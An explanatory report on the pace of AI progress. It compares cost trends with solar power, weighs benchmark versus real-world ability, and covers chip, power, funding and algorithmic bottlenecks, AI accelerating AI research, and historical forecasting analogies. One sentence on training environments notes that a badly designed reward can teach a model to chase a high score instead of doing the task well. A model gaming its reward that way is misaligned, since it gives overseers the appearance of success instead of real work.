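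AI prices are easier to compare with solar panel prices. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is about 95% a year, compared with 11% for solar modules. The rate depends heavily on the level and type of performance, and in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

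AI bills haven't fallen with the price of tokens, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, which uses more tokens per task, and people give them more work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves.

### Do benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work?

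OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the complex software that runs finished models. An earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and published in September, described agents that could carry out well-defined tasks of a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

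In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a writer known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, argues that benchmark curves greatly overstate practical ability. He converted models' scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons at 80% success and compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own work. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of early September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so that figure must have been about 12 minutes. The 33-fold gap is the fairer comparison because it uses the same models on both sides. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks, which a computer can mark.

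Naam notes three objections to his argument, including that the Epoch index may be the wrong starting point. Converting the index's scores into hours does add a second source of error, especially for the longest time horizons, where METR had few tasks.

Another possible explanation is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea can't work. If 15% were impossible, agents would have to finish 94% of the possible tasks to finish 80% of all tasks. On METR's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length but shorten the 50% horizon by only a third. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of the 33-fold gap. They can't easily explain Naam's further finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied, because a constant share of impossible tasks would lower the horizon without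 slowing its growth.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The three companies' public models are nearly level on the Epoch index, so this probably doesn't explain a 33-fold gap. Their unreleased models could differ more, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

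A difference in how people measure task length may matter more than any of these. METR times programmers who are new to a project. On METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their projects, a task that OpenAI counts as two hours could count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. OpenAI's 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a seventeenth of the 40 hours that METR's longer tasks suggest. Familiarity with the project could explain nearly all of that difference. Naam and METR would still be right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a week of an experienced employee's job.

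Epoch AI's tests on its own work also support him. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), two newer models that lead the Epoch index also failed to meet the standard for an employee. Even success at every task might not speed up the whole job much. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release new versions only moderately faster.

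### How the vertical axis changes the shape

Ability on real tasks seems to be growing about as fast as ability on benchmarks, at least at 50% success. On METR's curve, raising the success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length takes about 1.8 doublings of the time horizon. OpenAI's agents made that gain in seven months, equivalent to one doubling about every four months. This is only a rough check, since researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

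The shape of AI's progress curve depends on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI set the scale of its index by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is 11% higher than GPT-5's, while its time horizon of about 40 hours is 11 times as long. The 11% has no real meaning, because Epoch could have added 1,000 to every score without changing anything else. The 16-point gap reflects a difference in how likely the two models are to succeed on a given benchmark.

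In the next table, the horizon of an imaginary series of models starts at one hour and doubles every four months. The last column uses METR's curve with a β of 0.6.

| Month | 50% time horizon | Doublings since the start | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 14% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 6 | 86% |
| 36 | 512 hours | 9 | 97% |

A plot of the horizon in hours rises more and more steeply, a plot of doublings is a straight line, and a plot of success on 8-hour tasks flattens after the second year. Someone who followed only the 8-hour tasks might report a stall, although the models had improved at the same rate throughout. Scores on benchmarks with a maximum always flatten eventually, so test developers have to keep adding harder tasks.

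Partial credit can hide a threshold in the same way. If a job has ten parts, each with the same independent chance of success, and the result is usable only when all ten are right, raising that chance from 90% to 99% raises the share of usable results from about 35% to about 90%. A benchmark that awards points for each part would show a gain of nine percentage points, but an employer would find that a system that used to fail on most jobs now succeeds on most of them.

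## Which bottlenecks could slow AI, and do they resemble those of solar and batteries?

AI's recent growth depends on several rapidly expanding inputs. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the growth rates of three of them. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these give about 11-fold annual growth (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) in what AI researchers call "effective compute", where "compute" means computing power.

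The next table shows how much progress would slow if one of these inputs stopped growing. It measures pace by how fast the logarithm of effective compute grows. The last column uses the sixfold yearly gain in algorithms that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates.

| What stops growing | Remaining pace, algorithms improving 3-fold a year | Remaining pace, algorithms improving 6-fold a year |
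|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Spending on hardware | 62% | 71% |
| Spending and computing per dollar | 45% | 58% |
| Algorithms | 55% | 42% |

On these figures, a freeze in any one input would slow AI considerably but not stop it. The table probably understates the slowdown, because it treats the inputs as independent. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would slow progress in algorithms too.

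### Chips and memory

AI data centres now use so much memory that phones have become more expensive. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites the market researcher IDC, which says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall in 2026 and 2027.

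| | Polysilicon, 2004–2008 | Memory, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the product's cost | Up to a third of a solar panel | Very roughly a tenth of an AI chip's price |
| Time to build a new plant | Up to three years | Two to three years or more |
| Ways to use less | Thinner wafers, scrap, thin-film panels | More efficient models and software |
| Buyers who went short | Solar companies | Phone and PC makers |

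During the polysilicon shortage, solar companies competed with chipmakers for silicon. Chipmakers could afford almost any increase in its price because a finished chip contains very little silicon for what it sells for. AI companies are now in a similar position with memory, and can absorb price increases that the maker of a $150 phone can't. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, cost roughly $6,400 to make, nearly half of it for memory, and sold for $30,000 to $40,000. Doubling the price of memory would add about $3,000, less than 10% of what a buyer paid.

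Like polysilicon makers, memory makers had reason to expand slowly, because they had lost billions of dollars in 2023 after their previous expansion ended in a glut. If they all respond to today's prices by building new factories, another glut is quite likely late in the decade. The shortage therefore looks like a delay that hurts AI less than other industries.

One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Solar manufacturers never relied so heavily on a single company. A war or a major earthquake in Taiwan could interrupt AI for much longer than a price spike would, because a new factory for advanced chips takes several years to build and bring to full output.

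### Electricity and data centres

The price of electricity matters little to an AI developer. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs very roughly $50 billion, mostly for chips that last about five years, so the yearly cost is around $10 billion. Running it constantly takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $530 million, or about 5% of the total.

Getting the power at all is harder. A developer can build a data center in a year or two, but connecting it to the American grid often takes longer, and by late 2025 makers of large gas turbines were quoting delivery dates near the end of the decade. Electric cars had a similar problem in 1900, when most American homes had no electricity.

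Solar power and batteries could help here. Ember estimates that in sunny Las Vegas, they can cover 97% of a constant demand at $104 per megawatt-hour. Paying $104 instead of $60 would add less than 4% to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which a developer might well accept to open a year earlier. But the data centre would need more than 5 gigawatts of panels and about 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Ten such data centres would take about a tenth of the panels and a third of the batteries that forecasters expect the world to install in 2026. A rapid build-out in many places would therefore need gas, nuclear or grid power as well.

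### Money

AI companies have signed contracts they can pay for only if they keep growing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue that quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

| Growth in revenue per quarter | Time for total revenue to reach $895 billion |
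|---|---|
| None | 13 years |
| 20% | About 3 years |
| 47%, the latest rate | About 2 years |

Anthropic also has to pay staff and other costs, and such commitments usually fall due over many years, so the table is only a guide to how much depends on growth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. He points out that revenue pays for more compute, which leads to better models and more revenue. Solar manufacturers benefited from a similar cycle after Germany created a large market for panels.

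In solar, the cycle ended in overcapacity. Many manufacturers went bankrupt between 2011 and 2013, yet panels kept getting cheaper, partly because the factories already existed. If AI revenue disappointed investors, some developers would fail, and the survivors could rent their chips cheaply for a few years, until the chips became obsolete. After that, progress would suffer if nobody was willing to pay for the next generation, as happened with supersonic airliners. Unlike Concorde, which never had enough customers, AI has plenty, but it is unclear whether they will pay enough to cover spending that has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

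### Getting more from the same chips

During the polysilicon shortage, solar companies learned to make a watt of capacity from less silicon. AI developers can similarly use better software to reach a given ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as this reduction in the compute needed.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how better algorithms reduced the compute needed for image recognition. By 2019, researchers could match the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest with one forty-fourth of the original compute. The compute needed halved every 16 months, while hardware following Moore's law would have improved only 11-fold over the whole period.

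Ho and colleagues extended the idea to language models, using the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

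The estimate of how fast algorithms improve is very uncertain because only three families of models had enough data. Two imply gains of 4-fold and 5-fold a year, the third implies 20-fold, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The method also assumes that a new algorithm helps small and large models equally, which may be wrong. By the central estimate, algorithms alone add about 0.3 points of capability a year, a little over half of the 0.55 points that leading models gained.

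Even a much lower rate would be fast compared with solar power. Panel makers cut silicon use from about 15.6 to 5.4 grams per watt between 2001 and 2012, or roughly 9% a year. A sixfold annual gain is equivalent to a cut of 83% a year. But AI developers use the savings to train better models, so demand for chips keeps rising.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithms now matter more than the amount of compute in a training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports him saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news service, Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer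 might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

The statement covers only "most" cases, so it would still be true if Anthropic's largest models had used more, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. So efficient algorithms help much more with a limit on the size of one training run than with a general shortage of chips.

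### Training data and checkable answers

Language models first learn from good human writing, but the supply of it grows slowly. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. This works best when a computer can check the result.

Training on tasks with checkable answers has already produced large gains. After a model has learned from text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. 机器之心 reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss of 0.279, but their scores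 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's o3 predicted text slightly worse than the company's GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that part of this growth can't last. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute, raising its share to 50% increases its compute 50-fold, on top of any growth in the total. After that, its compute can grow little faster than the total. The article forecast that progress would slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. In METR's November estimate, time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't clearly arrived.

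AI's progress is also limited on tasks that can't be checked quickly. Models did much worse at judgment than at coding in METR's November tests, and more chips wouldn't by themselves provide a way to grade a research plan. Even when a task can be checked, people have to build the checks. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, according to 机器之心, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task well. Solar engineers had an easier time because they could measure a cell's efficiency within minutes, while reactor builders waited years to learn whether a design had saved money. AI's progress on long research projects may depend on similarly slow feedback.

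### Pauses and laws

Companies and governments could also slow AI on purpose. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If such a delay held back all AI progress by six weeks, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, time horizons would be about 23% shorter at any given date than without the delay. The real effect is probably smaller, because most other research can continue.

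Political limits lasted much longer in aviation. The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land stood from 1973 until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. But the ban was not supersonic flight's only problem, since Concorde burned three to four times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. Safety rules likewise explain only part of the rise in nuclear costs. Both sets of rules restricted technologies with weak finances. AI has eager buyers and several competing developers, so a limit on one company would mostly send customers to another, though a limit on all of them could slow progress a great deal. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None of the proposals had become law by early December.

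Efficient algorithms make such laws harder to write. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify the largest models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold lower threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. The lower threshold would also be harder to enforce, because a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, compared with about 32,000 for 10²⁶. A few thousand chips in an ordinary data centre are much harder for inspectors to find than a nuclear reactor.

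Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss instead. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. He also fears that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Solar companies turned to scrap silicon and thin-film panels when polysilicon ran short, and AI developers would have just as much reason to look for a substitute.

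### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A cheaper solar panel helps people invent a better one only by attracting buyers whose money pays for research. AI can do some of the research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026.

In November, METR published its assessment of how much this was helping Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

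The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

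METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks a very large part of the speed-up comes from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so outsiders must trust METR's judgment on the cause of the speed-up and, to a lesser extent, on its size.

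The index alone should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, when Ho and colleagues tested a way of detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. METR used different data and methods, but any method can give wrong results on a short series of noisy scores. Second, Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed in about April 2024, well before AI could do much research. The rate of progress can therefore double without much help from AI.

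Still, the assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR, in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

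### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress means AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Let a be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and c the growth rate of training compute. If c stays the same, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve

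2 + c/a

times as fast. With sixfold yearly growth in efficiency and fourfold growth in compute, this is about 2.8, within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labour when the compute for experiments is fixed. Making algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast would then take 2.8², or about eight times, as much effective labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten.

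Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports are weak evidence. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much time it saves them.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, this speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November under even their most aggressive model. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers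 without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Several of the methods give dates in 2027, but most of these rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either source would affect many of the dates at once. One simple extrapolation predicts a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 even if progress doesn't accelerate further. Another, based on the staff's estimates of how much AI helps them, gives mid-2028.

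Whether the feedback keeps strengthening depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first step of progress takes a year, and each step doubles the speed of research.

| Work needed for each step, compared with the last | Years for 5 steps | Years for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 times as much | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 times as much | 5 | 10 |
| 3 times as much | 13 | 113 |

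In the first two rows, progress keeps accelerating, and the formula implies infinitely many steps within a few years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and note that in real systems, frictions usually slow it long before then, producing an S-curve. They say it is unknown at what point this would happen in AI research.

One likely bottleneck is work that AI can't speed up. Amdahl's law applies here too, with AI in place of extra processors. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the rest no faster, a job that used to take 100 days takes 8 + 20, or 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster overall.

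| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

In the 80% example, the unchanged work grows from a fifth of the total time to about 70%. Similarly, once other savings in coal power had run out, the cost of fuel limited further reductions. At Anthropic, the slow part might be waiting for experiments to finish, deciding which results matter, or building the next data centre.

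Cotra's square-root formula has no such ceiling because it assumes, unlike Amdahl's law, that researchers with more time to think can partly make up for fewer experiments, for instance by choosing them better or running smaller ones. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and it may change as AI learns to do more of the job. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent ceiling, but the redactions prevent anyone else from checking it.

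Chip design is a partial precedent. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet chipmakers still needed 18 times as many researchers to keep transistor density growing at a steady rate. But those computers mostly did calculations and layouts, and people had to do the rest of the research. AI could do more of that work. As of October 2026, METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

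## How far can these historical cases guide forecasts about AI?

People who disagree about the future of AI often cite the same histories. Solar power is the standard example of growth that lasted longer than forecasters expected, and aircraft speed is the standard example of growth that ended. Each comparison depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that AI resembles the older technology in whatever caused the outcome. Stating this assumption makes it easier to test.

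### The argument from solar power

Energy forecasters kept expecting solar power to level off, but it kept growing. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues that they went wrong because people find exponential growth hard to imagine, and gives the early spread of COVID-19 as another example. Anything that doubles twice a year, it notes, grows about a millionfold in ten years. It concludes that because AI is also growing exponentially, most people must be underestimating it.

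Official solar forecasts were far too low, but a more likely explanation is that modellers set the wrong limits on cost and growth. Applying this lesson to AI would require evidence that AI forecasters rely on similar limits. Forecasters also wrongly expected rising nuclear costs to fall. Both cases are evidence against predicting that a trend will change direction without a good reason, but neither shows how often trends continue.

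The epidemic is a weaker comparison because epidemiologists knew from the start that the virus couldn't infect more people than exist. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

Piper (2024), in *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI*, contrasts the solar forecasts, which wrongly predicted that growth would level off, with the opposite mistake of assuming that growth will continue. A baby who doubled in weight in three months and kept doubling at that rate would weigh trillions of pounds at the age of ten. Piper thinks neither comparison can settle whether larger AI models will keep getting better, and that forecasters have to study the causes of each trend. The claim about studying causes is slightly too strong for solar power, where statistical forecasts that ignored how panels are made did better than experts. However, solar installations look set to fall in 2026, so a forecast of levelling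 off will probably be right this year.

### The argument that every exponential ends

Nothing physical can double forever, so AI's exponential growth must end. But we can't conclude that it will end soon without knowing roughly where the limit is.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling, to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The best fit put the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the fitted ceiling must be very roughly 200 minutes.

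The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its trend line by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for every model. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives GPT-2's horizon as two seconds, so any error on it is negligible when measured in minutes.

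| Model | Horizon | Squared error from a 20% miss (minutes²) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.00004 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 1.2 |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 minutes | 353 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 173 minutes | 1,197 |

The newest model therefore counts about a thousand times as much as GPT-4. A handful of models from 2025 largely determine the curve, and over one year exponential growth is hard to tell from a straight line. The S-curve typically missed an estimate by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. Neither miss is large compared with the uncertainty in the data. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

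Ge and colleagues cautioned that they had tested each curve only on the data used to fit it, that comparing curves fitted in different ways wasn't fair, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same aim but a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

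The forecast failed almost at once.

| METR's estimate published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

The estimate for Opus 4.5, which was not among the paper's 15 models, was already above the ceiling of about 3.3 hours when the paper came out, though its wide interval left room for doubt. The interval for Opus 4.6, which METR published 11 days after the date on the paper, started at 5.3 hours, so all of it was above the ceiling. Mythos Preview was hard to measure because only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months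 from one hour in February 2025 gives about 8 hours in November 2026, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

METR had rejected logistic curves because growth showed no sign of slowing, and early data say very little about a ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, which multiplies two components:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

Here h is the time horizon, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, B is the quality of the base model, and R is its ability to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. B and R each follow their own S-curve. When B flattens, growth in R can keep the product rising, so a series of separate inventions can look like a single exponential. The fit put the inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's trend until early July 2026 and then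 flattened.

Time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November, which counts against this forecast too. It doesn't refute the model, because developers may have found a new source of improvement since February. Forecasters can correctly predict that one component will stop improving and still be wrong about overall progress. Engineers, for example, correctly warned that clock speeds would stall, but chips for neural networks kept getting faster.

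The choice of scale also complicates these forecasts, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out. Progress on Epoch's capabilities index is nearly a straight line, so someone who looked only at that index would see no exponential curve and would have no reason to expect one to end.

### How long does a poorly understood trend last?

Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, puts the S-curve paper first in a list of cases where people expected a trend to flatten too early. The list also includes United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off from the date of the forecast. He accepts that all exponentials end, but he recommends Lindy's law to someone who has no idea why a trend exists. The law assumes that the trend will last about as long again as it already has.

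The rule has two premises. The forecaster knows nothing about the cause of the trend, and is looking at it at a random moment in its life. If the trend is A years old, the share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It will last at least t more years if that share is no greater than A/(A + t), so the probability is

P = A / (A + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. With t = 2, P is 7/9, so the trend has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. P is one half when t equals A, so the median is seven more years. Alexander writes that we should expect another seven years "on average", but the mean of this distribution is infinite.

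The answer depends on the start date, and several are defensible.

| Start of the trend | Age in late 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, neural networks win the ImageNet contest | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| 2018, OpenAI releases GPT-1 | 8 years | 20% | 38% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2024, growth speeds up | about 2.5 years | 44% | 67% |

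Alexander mentions GPT-1 as another possible start and dates it to 2017, which would give 18%. The 2024 date matters most because he applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape". A speed-up is a change of shape, so by that definition the trend that began in 2019 has already ended. The rule covers changes in either direction, so the 22% includes the chance that progress accelerates again.

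The rule also assumes that people apply it at a random moment in a trend's life, which is doubtful. People tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has just become impressive or expensive, which may well be late in its life. The airspeed record, for example, rose quickly from 1913 to 1965. Someone applying the rule in 1939 would have correctly expected another 26 years of rapid improvement, but someone applying it in 1960 would have expected another 47 when only five remained.

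Alexander offers the rule only to people who don't trust any explicit model of AI, and forecasters do know roughly how fast spending and computing power are growing and how long a data centre takes to build. Still, the rule's 22% estimate is a useful check on anyone who is almost certain that progress will stop by 2028. Two more years at the current rate would take the time horizon from 40 hours to about 4,000 hours, or two working years.

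### The argument from flight

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compared AI to aeroplanes in his essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He was answering sceptics who thought the brain too complex and too poorly understood to match soon. He replied that birds are complex too, and engineers in 1900 understood them poorly, yet aeroplanes arrived within a few years of engines becoming light and powerful enough. He argued that if computing power limits AI as engines limited flight, and developers are about to have as much of it as a brain uses, human-level AI should follow without a long delay.

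The history of engines supports the idea that breakthroughs come soon after the hardware is good enough. The Wrights flew about two years after car engines became light enough, and the ImageNet result of 2012 came soon after chips became fast enough. But Samuel Langley's crashes show that an excellent engine wasn't sufficient for flight.

A forecaster also has to identify the limiting input in advance, which is easy to get wrong. Someone in 1920 might reasonably have said that electric cars were limited by the electricity supply, when they also needed a much better battery.

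*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives figures that make the argument testable for AI. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs passed that number around early 2023. Nearly four years later, AI can do much that it couldn't then, but it still does badly when research calls for judgment. If success means replacing a good researcher, the delay since then is already longer than the Wrights' two years. Erdil concludes that today's algorithms are still worse than the brain's in many areas. A few more years of delay would still fit Kokotajlo's main point, that complexity is a poor reason to expect many decades.

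### Will AI progress be continuous?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the effects of AI would grow continuously. When many people compete to build a valuable technology, somebody can usually build a slightly worse version before anyone builds an extremely good one, and the slightly worse version will be nearly as valuable. He therefore expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

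Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, disputed this in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He argued that people can nearly always find a smooth curve after an event, but seldom know beforehand which curve will stay smooth or what will happen at a given point on it. He also thought regulation and slow institutions could keep AI from adding much to economic output until it was powerful enough not to need them.

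AI Impacts' search for jumps gives some support to Christiano's view. The jumps it found made up little of total progress and mostly occurred on measures that few people had been trying to improve. AI companies, by contrast, compete hard on the main measures of AI, and METR's time horizons show no jump comparable to the first transatlantic telegraph.

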